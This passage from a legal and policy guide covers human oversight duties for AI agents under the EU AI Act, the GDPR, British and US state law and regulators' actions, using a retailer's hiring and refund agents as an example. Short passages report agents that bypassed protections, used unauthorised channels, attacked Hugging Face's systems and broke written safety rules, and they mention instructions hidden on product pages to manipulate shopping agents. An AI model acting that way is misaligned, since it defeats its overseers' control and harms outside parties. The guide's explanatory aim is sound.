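Lawyers and engineers call the tendency in (b) automation bias. The provider can't remove this bias but can help the overseer stay aware of it through the interface, instructions and training materials. Showing the agent's verdict in large green letters above the CV would make it harder for her to stay aware.

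These duties concern what the overseer must be able to do, and they don't require a person to approve each output. Paragraph 5 comes closest to requiring approval, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Lawmakers wrote an approval rule for that case but not for hiring, so a human on the loop can in principle satisfy Article 14 for a hiring agent. Whether one person could follow the agent well enough depends on the facts, and other laws may still require a person to decide.

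### What the deployer must do under Article 26

The oversight measures in Article 14, such as a stop button, are of little use if the person using them doesn't know how they work. Article 26 therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This excludes a junior assistant who must ask her manager before overruling the agent, as well as a manager who has the authority but lacks the training, having never seen the system's instructions.

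The deployer also has to:

- take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
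- tell people when it uses a listed system to make or assist decisions about them

Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

Gardhouse and colleagues think these duties are too light because, in their reading, a provider must design and describe oversight measures, but the deployer doesn't clearly have to carry them out. This seems too pessimistic, since Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the human oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. If the instructions tell the retailer to have a trained recruiter review every rejection of a candidate with a disability, the retailer would breach Article 26 by ignoring them.

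Their criticism is stronger where the instructions are vague. If a provider writes only "ensure appropriate human oversight", the deployer has little to follow, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the monitoring duty also depends on the instructions. A deployer should read the instructions before buying and ask for the review points, staffing assumptions and stop procedure in writing.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

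Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to systems of any risk class. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's explanatory recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because someone who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. Contractual necessity can work in unusual cases. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and might have no practical way to find suitable candidates without an automatic first sift. An employer relying on consent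 or contractual necessity must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision.

Under the same guidelines, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if human involvement is only token, such as an employee clicking on each result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

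The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions. The referring court in Wiesbaden had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

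The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain the decision, even though the lender usually wouldn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, which did know, would have no such duty.

A vendor that scores applicants on its own account, as SCHUFA scored borrowers, may be making the automated decision itself if employers nearly always follow the score. If the vendor only processes data on the retailer's instructions, responsibility stays with the retailer. In either arrangement, having a recruiter at the end of the process doesn't by itself settle whether the decision is automated.

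The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A high agreement rate does not prove strong reliance, because a good ranking would often match a careful recruiter's own view. Better evidence would be whether the recruiter opens the applications, how long she spends on them and what she does with doubtful cases. Article 22 may also change, since the Commission proposed new wording in November 2025.

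### Britain and two American states

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Any assessment of whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The more the outcome depends on the agent's assessment of a person, the harder it is to show that the recruiter was meaningfully involved.

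British law is more permissive and generally lets an organisation make significant decisions without a person, provided that it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Hiring agents can easily trigger these limits, because applicants mention disabilities, religious voluntary work or union posts in their CVs, and an agent that reads the whole document may use all of it.

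California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete test. Its regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Technology escapes the rules if a human reviewer:

1. knows how to interpret and use its output
2. reviews and analyses that output along with any other relevant information
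3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Otherwise the business must give notice before using the technology and explain on request how it used it. It must also let people opt out, with some exceptions. For example, an employer needn't offer an opt-out from a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

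The Los Angeles shop must also follow separate state employment rules, in force since October 2025. These cover even systems that only help a person decide, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. The employment rules therefore still apply when a recruiter meets all three conditions of the privacy test.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027 to technology that materially influences consequential decisions, including decisions about jobs. A deployer must tell people that it uses such technology. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must explain the decision in plain language, let the person correct inaccurate data, and offer human review to the extent commercially reasonable. Many guides still describe the 2024 act, so a deployer should work from the new law's text.

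| Law | What a human reviewer changes |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing about the high-risk class; Article 14 requires oversight in any case |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Takes the decision outside the article if the review is genuine |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Takes the decision outside if the involvement is meaningful; without it, most decisions are lawful with safeguards |
| California privacy regulations | Takes the technology outside if the reviewer meets all three conditions |
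| Colorado SB 26-189 | Does not by itself take the decision outside, since influence on the decision is enough; people can ask for review afterwards |

A company operating in several of these places could run a separate review process in each, or design one that meets the strictest requirements for reviewers. California's three conditions are a sensible starting point because an auditor can check them. A reviewer who meets them would probably also satisfy the British test and the European guidelines, although neither authority has adopted California's wording.

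### What a financial regulator expects

Regulators in some industries have begun to address agents directly. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* from FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, lists risks including agents acting without human validation and approval, agents exceeding the scope the user intended, and multi-step behaviour that is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, how to track its actions, and how to restrict what it can do.

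The report creates no new legal requirements, but FINRA's existing rules require brokerage firms to supervise their business, and a firm can't hand that duty to software. If an agent places unsuitable trades, an examiner can ask who was supervising and what they could see. For a firm in a regulated industry, the sector's general supervision rules may apply well before any AI-specific law does.

### Can an agent satisfy Article 14?

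Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes that a person can follow the system's behaviour as it happens and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. They argue that this kind of control is hard to establish over agents.

People may be unable to oversee agents effectively, because agents act faster than people can read and may delegate work to other agents, and because researchers have a limited understanding of how the models reach their choices. An emergency switch that fires on certain events works only if somebody foresaw those events, and rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The maker of a hiring agent may also know too little about the language model inside it to explain its limits to a recruiter, because the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough.

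The objection is strongest against open-ended agents. An agent told to "fill the vacancies in Dublin" might search social media, write to candidates' former employers and reject people without listing them for anyone to check, so the recruiter couldn't override rejections she didn't know about.

It is weaker as a reading of the text. Article 14 doesn't use the words "real time", and it requires each ability only so far as is appropriate and proportionate. A person presses the stop button in (e), so nobody has to have predicted the trigger, although someone does have to notice that something is wrong. Halting in a safe state also doesn't require undoing past actions. If the refund agent stops making payments and leaves its records in order, it has reached a safe state, even though the money from yesterday's mistaken refunds is gone.

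#### Oversight fixed in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept that watching each action defeats the purpose of an agent and that reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts. A responsible person writes an agenda that sets out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case over to a person. The agent works within this agenda, and people step in when one of the conditions applies. The responsible person then inspects what happened and revises the agenda for the next round.

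One example is an agent that manages a research leader's email and handles dozens of messages an hour. Each meeting it declines may seem reasonable to decline, but together the refusals could cut a student off from supervision. A hiring agent could do similar damage by rejecting applicants with career breaks, each for a plausible reason. If the agenda names career breaks as a concern, the inspector knows to look for that pattern.

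Baum and colleagues match their proposal to Article 14(4). In their mapping, being able to inspect the agent's conduct serves point (a), stating the agenda as reasons serves (c), and being able to revise the agenda, together with technical limits and hand-over triggers, serves (d) and (e). They leave out (b), on over-reliance, which is a significant gap because someone who has written a careful agenda may trust the agent more and inspect it less. They do acknowledge the danger that agendas and inspection records will exist only for show.

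The proposal shows that Article 14 can be read sensibly for agents, but not that present agents comply. Baum and colleagues write that current evidence suggests agents don't meet their conditions, and that organisations should defer high-risk deployments that depend on those conditions until agents meet them. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents and excludes institutional supervisors. In a retailer, for example, recruiters, managers and lawyers may disagree about what the agenda should contain. Baum and colleagues also leave open whether writing such an agenda could count as a substantial modification that turns a deployer into a provider.

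#### Evidence for each action

Sirkkavaara (2026) gave a second reply in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum. He argues that checking a model before deployment can't satisfy Article 14, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. For example, an agent with permission to read, export and delete data might use all three in a row to steal records. He therefore wants software to assess every consequential action as it happens, then permit it, refuse it or send it to a person, and record the reason in a log that shows any tampering. He promotes an open-source tool for this purpose.

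He also wants the software to report how uncertain its risk estimate is. An estimated risk of 0.4 deserves more caution if the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is probably between 0.35 and 0.45.

Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that this starts too late. He would first ask why anyone gave one agent permission to read, export and delete the same data. He also warned that the checking software could become as opaque as the agent, and compared the idea with banking, where nobody reviews every keystroke. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to staff, and that without records of what an agent did, outsiders can't test the original justification for its permissions. The two positions are compatible, because limiting permissions reduces the number of dangerous actions available, and the records show whether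 the limits worked.

Records alone don't amount to oversight, though. They help the recruiter understand the agent and the retailer prove what happened, but an applicant whose rejection is fully documented has still lost the job. The protective part of the proposal is the step that holds an action before it takes effect, and software performs most of that step. Sirkkavaara offers an argument and a design but no results from a deployment, and his per-action standard goes beyond the wording of Article 14, which doesn't specify a unit of oversight.

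Nannini and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion than Gardhouse and colleagues. They find that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. That seems the best-supported position, and under it agents with fixed tools, a defined task and outputs that a person can check could still comply. The retailer's hiring agent can be one of these if it produces a decision and a reason for each application and holds rejections until a recruiter has had a real chance to reverse them. No authority has had to rule on the question, because the Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply. The technical standards that should give providers firmer guidance are still being prepared.

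### The retailer's two agents

In Dublin, the hiring agent will be a high-risk system whether or not a recruiter signs off on its choices. If the retailer bought the agent for hiring, the retailer will have a deployer's duties under Article 26. Gardhouse and colleagues note that private employers like the retailer won't need the formal assessment of effects on fundamental rights that Article 27 requires of public bodies and some lenders and insurers. Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts the retailer from letting the agent reject applicants on its own. The recruiter's review therefore helps the retailer comply with the GDPR now, and from December 2027 the retailer will also have to show that she is trained, has authority and can stop the system.

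Refunds are not on the Annex III list, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to the refund agent. Nannini and colleagues list two other sets of rules that apply to customer-service agents in general, the AI Act's transparency article and the GDPR. The transparency article has applied to these agents since August 2026 and requires that customers be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system. Under the GDPR, because the agent handles names, addresses and purchase histories, the retailer must limit its access to the data it needs, keep the data secure and correct mistakes.

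Article 22 will rarely apply to refusing a refund on a £35 kettle, because the refusal doesn't affect the customer as seriously as losing a job or a loan. It could apply if the agent's fraud label barred someone from all future refunds, or if the sum was large for a customer with little money. The retailer should therefore treat the label as a separate decision and have a person check it before it takes effect.

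Consumer law applies whether a person or an agent handles the claim. In Britain, a customer whose kettle arrives cracked generally has 30 days to reject it for a full refund, which the retailer must pay within 14 days of agreeing that it is due. Online shoppers in the EU can usually withdraw from a purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer has broken the law even though no oversight rule required a person to monitor the agent. The British payment deadline also limits how the retailer can use approvals, since a refund the agent has granted can't wait three weeks for someone to sign it off.

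If the retailer let the refund agent offer customers payment by instalments and judge whether they could afford it, the agent would be assessing people's creditworthiness, which is on the Annex III list. Articles 14 and 26 would then apply, as would the fundamental rights assessment, which the hiring agent doesn't require. The retailer should therefore repeat the inventory whenever it gives an agent a new tool or task.

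## Judging whether oversight rules are tightening

The AI Act's oversight duties were due to apply to the retailer's hiring agent in Dublin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027. By the end of November, British regulators had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their agents, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating AI companies too. Oversight rules therefore appear to be loosening if you look only at the deadlines, but tightening if you look only at what regulators are doing.

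It helps to consider separately what a rule requires, when it takes effect and whether anyone enforces it. A strict duty that starts in 2027 does not help an applicant whom an agent rejects before then. Even a mild duty can matter a great deal if an inspector asks about it. Enforcement also varies in strength, and a letter asking questions burdens a company far less than a fine.

Autumn 2025 is a fair starting point for the comparison because the EU's postponement, Britain's new law on automated decisions and a presidential order against state AI laws all came later. Proposals show what lawmakers want, but nobody has to obey them yet.

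### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to a lawyers' note, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, a delay of sixteen months. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, a delay of a year.

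The Omnibus's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers still chose fixed start dates for the duties instead of tying them to the publication of the standards. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless lawmakers amend the Act again.

A system that reaches the market before its start date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a vendor starts selling a hiring agent in October 2027 and never redesigns it, a retailer might use it for years without owing the Act's duties for deployers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Agents tend to change often, as vendors add tools and swap in new language models, so the exemption may not last long. But vendors and regulators could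 easily disagree about whether replacing only the language model is a significant change.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, on human oversight, but it weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, without having to guarantee any particular level of it.

Duties between companies became stronger. If a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give it specified information, technical access and help. Providers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with their suppliers of models and tools. Breaking these rules can now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The changes partly address the concern that the maker of a hiring agent knows too little about the language model inside it.

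The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, also gained power to inspect companies and impose recurring penalties. With some exceptions, it alone now supervises systems, such as Claude Code and Codex, whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities will generally supervise a vendor that builds a hiring agent on another company's model.

The same law added bans, applying from December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists them together as a ninth prohibited practice. The bans have little to do with overseeing agents, but they make it hard to call the Omnibus pure deregulation.

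Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act places too heavy a burden on high-risk systems, and that lawmakers should have reduced it instead of postponing it. Someone who finds Article 14 too weak for agents could also call the changes cosmetic, because delaying the duty won't by itself make an agent easier for an overseer to follow in 2027 than in 2026.

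The best defence of the delay is that standards were missing, and companies can't build to requirements nobody has specified. That defence depends on the standards arriving. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk could also help, but it had not adopted the final version by 20 November. Raposo's description is fair so far on human oversight.

### Consumers who choose their own confirmations

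On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with rules that apply directly in every member state. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, identifies Article 26 of the proposal as the most important part for businesses that use AI. This article is unrelated to Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out deployers' duties.

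It would apply to traders that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts without human intervention, including a shop's own assistant. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of these settings, which she could change at any time:

- she confirms every contract the agent proposes
- she confirms only contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as a price limit
- she confirms none

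Suppose the retailer's Irish website had an assistant that reorders coffee pods. A customer could let it spend up to €20 without asking, so it would buy a €12 box by itself but ask her before buying a €60 machine. Whenever it asked, it would have to show her the key information before she committed. She would keep her consumer rights even if she had let it buy everything without asking.

A conflict of interest would override her waiver of confirmations. If a coffee brand paid the retailer to suggest its pods, the assistant would have to disclose the payment and get her confirmation. An agent funded by commission would therefore have to ask often, while one funded by subscriptions could buy without asking. This would reverse the usual effect of payment by outcome, which rewards a vendor for asking people less. William Fry notes that a shop always has an interest in selling its own goods, so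 its assistant might never be able to buy from the shop's catalogue without asking.

This proposal would tighten the rules on disclosure and on who sets an agent's autonomy. A trader couldn't choose the starting mode for its customers' purchases, as Anthropic did for Claude Code's actions. But the proposal wouldn't require a human in the loop, since a consumer whose agent had no conflict of interest could turn off confirmation altogether. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and only 11% trusted it to place an order, so few would probably start with no confirmations. Their caution might fade with practice, because experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions by hand than new users did.

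The proposal would also affect the refund agent, because another article would let customers ask to communicate with a person in after-sales service when other means don't work. The retailer would need staff who can take over a disputed refund, even though the AI Act doesn't treat refunds as high-risk.

The proposal also leaves gaps. Financial services fall outside Article 26, and national law would still determine who pays when an agent misreads an instruction. The ban on manipulative interfaces does not cover shops that manipulate the agent itself, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases that it investigates itself. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would start 12 months after it enters into force.

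### Britain's regulators and the launch of Muse

Britain has no general AI law. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, meaning one for the most capable models. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator. In the meantime, four existing regulators have applied the laws they already enforce:

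- the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), for consumer law
- the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for financial services
- the Information Commission's Office (ICO), for data protection
- Ofcom, for communications and online safety

They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

The CMA had already published guidance on agents in March. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA expects traders to have people regularly review their agents' work, including how the agents handle refunds and complaints, and to fix problems quickly.

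In October the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute. Agents in tests had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The ICO asked what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place. It also requested evidence on how organisations manage agents' data protection risks, and it continued a formal investigation into xAI's Grok.

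The FCA told MPs on 13 October that it wasn't seeking new powers over AI for now. Six days later, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), it confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Under those rules, a bank might have to report that an employee had stopped its agent from sending a large payment to the wrong account. An approval step would therefore help the regulator as well as the bank, because a near-miss can be reported only if somebody notices it.

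The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by its four regulators, followed on 30 October. It sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual users. Lewis Silkin quotes the regulators as saying that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what it expects of firms that bring such agents to market. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that the regulators expect firms to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements. An update that removes a confirmation step can change which rules apply, even if the product's purpose stays the same. A vendor that gives its agent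 more autonomy would therefore need to repeat its legal assessment.

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain eight days after the letter. Muse can shop, chase refunds and renew car insurance. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reported more than 10 million downloads since its American launch in September. Three of the regulators published statements the same day.

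The CMA (2026) announced that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of talks, and that suppliers must let consumers easily control what an agent can access and how autonomously it acts. According to a Politico comparison relayed by the Egyptian news site El Balad, Meta's American terms generally cap its liability at $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct and fraud, while the British terms set no cap. The British terms hold Meta to reasonable skill and care, a standard that consumer law already implies. This is the clearest sign that supervision under existing law had an effect, although no court has yet applied that standard to a personal agent's mistakes.

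The ICO disclosed in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), the ICO's director for regulatory risk, promised action against companies that rush to market without meaningful user controls. Guidance on agents will follow in spring 2027.

The FCA addressed the whole industry in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers reports that the FCA expects regulated firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls can manage the risks in real time. A technology company may also need the FCA's authorisation if its agent makes payments or gives financial advice. According to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026), the FCA added on 30 November that agents need clear limits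 to protect consumers.

Regulators' influence before a launch depends partly on the company's willingness to cooperate. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), relaying WIRED, reports that Meta declined the FCA's suggestion of a supervised trial of Muse in its sandbox. The FCA's head of innovation said that Meta had told the regulator about the launch only the month before, and that such tests take weeks or months to plan. Days before the launch, an agent in the sandbox bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's under a mandate that limited its spending per transaction and per month. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such limit built in, although Meta says Muse asks for approval before it completes a purchase.

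Other changes have gone the opposite way. The British rules on automated decisions that took effect in February 2026, which cover the retailer's hiring agent, are looser than the article they replaced. Ministers have also pressed regulators to help AI businesses. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle, as technology and business secretaries, asked 19 regulators for plans to support safe innovation, with yearly progress reports. A regulator can do this and still supervise agents strictly, but it now has to report to ministers in writing on its support for innovation.

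### Federal and state policy in the United States

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. An executive order can't overturn a state law, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage states from passing strict laws or lead companies to delay complying with them.

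Colorado's case doesn't clearly show that effect. The order criticised a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", the state's 2024 AI Act, which the state replaced in 2026. But Colorado's legislature had postponed the act in August 2025, before the order, after businesses objected.

The federal government has asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Courts cannot enforce the accord. That week, CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (both 2026) reported the president's position that the country was "not going to be putting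 on brakes".

The next day an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so that incident can't have prompted it. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without any new AI law. If a vendor advertised that a person approves every payment and its agent paid without asking, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. An investigation doesn't show that anyone broke the law, and this one is in tension with the president's opposition to restraint.

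New duties come mainly from the states. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has its own frontier law. These laws may make the model inside an agent safer, but they don't specify who should oversee a retailer's refund agent.

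California's ban on dismissals decided by AI alone applies directly to the deployer. If the retailer used an agent to flag shop assistants in Los Angeles for poor sales, it couldn't let the agent dismiss them. The ban's effect then depends largely on how closely a manager must review each case before approving it, since a manager who approves forty dismissals in ten minutes has technically taken part in each decision.

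### Singapore's guidance for agents

In January 2026, before most other countries had addressed agents specifically, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to decide in advance where a person must approve its actions, particularly irreversible ones. It also recommends checking whether the approvers are still paying attention. The framework addresses the practical problem of overseeing agents more directly than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems and leaves the choice of approval points to providers and deployers.

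The framework is voluntary. *How human should an AI agent seem?*, an opinion article in The Business Times, reports that in October the same authority also started three initiatives for testing agents, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, released guidelines on managing AI risks. These guidelines don't have the force of law, but the Monetary Authority can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risks. This gives a bank a reason to comply that the retailer doesn't have.

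### Tighter rules, or later rules and closer supervision

The table compares late 2026 with autumn 2025. It leaves out the Digital Fairness Act because the EU hasn't adopted it.

| Jurisdiction | What the text demands | When it applies | Whether anyone enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Unchanged on human oversight; stronger duties between suppliers, weaker duty to train staff | Looser: 16 months later for hiring and credit, a year later for products | Tighter on paper: the AI Office can inspect, but high-risk duties haven't started |
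| UK | Looser law on automated decisions; more detailed guidance on agents | Unchanged: existing law already applies | Tighter: enquiries, talks before launch and voluntary monitoring |
| US, federal | No new binding duty; an order against state laws and a voluntary accord | No date to meet | Tighter: an FTC investigation |
| US, states | Tighter: frontier laws in New York and Illinois, and limits on AI dismissals in California | Mixed: New York starts in January 2027; Colorado later than first planned | Too early to judge |
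| Singapore | Tighter, but voluntary: guidance written for agents | The agent framework has been available since January 2026 | Slightly tighter for banks, through supervision |

The case that oversight rules are tightening is strongest over a longer period. In 2023 no EU law required a provider to build human oversight into a hiring agent, but one will from the end of 2027. The postponed duties are still law, the EU has set fixed dates for them, and several American states are adding laws despite federal opposition. On this view, the Omnibus only delays the tightening.

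The weakness of that case is that much of it depends on rules that have not yet taken effect. Both the EU and Colorado have already postponed a start date as it approached, so companies have some reason to expect another delay. A vendor that paid to prepare for August 2026 gained less than one that waited, and both will remember this when deciding whether to prepare for December 2027.

Over the past year, deadlines have loosened, but regulators have begun to ask about agents by name and have used laws already in force. So far, though, they have mostly asked questions and negotiated changes. In its early work on agents, the DRCF observed that agents run at machine speed while people check them at human speed, which applies to regulators' staff as well as deployers'. A first large penalty for poor oversight of an agent would show that regulators have moved from supervision to enforcement. Another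 postponement of the EU's high-risk duties in 2027 would suggest that those duties are weaker than they look.

The retailer therefore shouldn't plan its oversight around the AI Act's deadlines. The CMA's guidance on human reviews of refunds already covers its refund agent in Britain. More than a year before the high-risk duties reach the hiring agent in Dublin, a regulator could ask who carries out those reviews.

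## Legal exposure without an oversight structure

Suppose a rejected applicant's lawyer learns that nobody was overseeing the retailer's hiring agent. Few laws make it an offence just to run an agent unsupervised. A court or regulator would instead treat the agent's act as the retailer's own, then ask whether the retailer broke a rule or failed to take care. The lack of oversight hurts the retailer most on the question of care, because it has no evidence that it was careful.

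### Why the agent's act counts as the company's

An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who was acting on personal business. This defense does not apply to software, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a survey of agent liability by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

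The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated part of the airline's own website as a separate legal entity.

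The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given Moffatt wrong information on which he reasonably relied. He received about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada lost partly because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Records showing that staff regularly checked the chatbot's answers against the fare rules would have been useful evidence. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, so the case is more useful for its reasoning than as precedent.

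California has put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the Los Angeles shop's hiring agent rejects an applicant unlawfully, the retailer can't defend itself by saying the agent made the decision on its own. The applicant must still prove the rest of her case, and the retailer can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the vendor shares the blame. But a retailer that never monitored its agent will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

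Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, takes the same view of agents. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, reports that he objected in September to "anthropomorphizing" these tools. He said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

That doesn't describe every incident. OpenAI attributed its agents' attack on Hugging Face to models "resorting to misaligned strategies", which is hard to call following instructions. Brinsa's example is a coding agent that broke its written safety rules but stayed within the access its owner had given it. He argues that whoever granted the access gave the agent the power to do harm, even if nobody ordered the harm. This is a better basis for responsibility than Ferguson's because it applies whether or not the agent obeyed. Neither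 view is law, and Ferguson's remarks came with no new rule or court decision.

Treating an AI agent's act as the company's doesn't necessarily make the company liable. A driver may not be liable for a crash if the brakes on his well-maintained van fail without warning. Similarly, a retailer that limited its agent's permissions and checked its work can argue that it took reasonable care.

Vendors may be liable alongside their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that Workday, which makes hiring software, was legally the employers' agent and so could be liable for discrimination. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

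### Regulatory fines

The table lists the maximum fines most relevant to the retailer's two agents. The last column assumes worldwide annual turnover of €2 billion or £2 billion, depending on the law.

| Law | Example of a breach | Maximum fine | At 2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Using a high-risk hiring agent without competent overseers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €60 million |
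| EU GDPR | Rejecting applicants with no genuine human review | €20 million or 4% | €80 million |
| UK GDPR | Denying applicants the safeguards for automated decisions | £17.5 million or 4% | £80 million |
| British consumer law | Misleading customers about refunds | £300,000 or 10% | £200 million |
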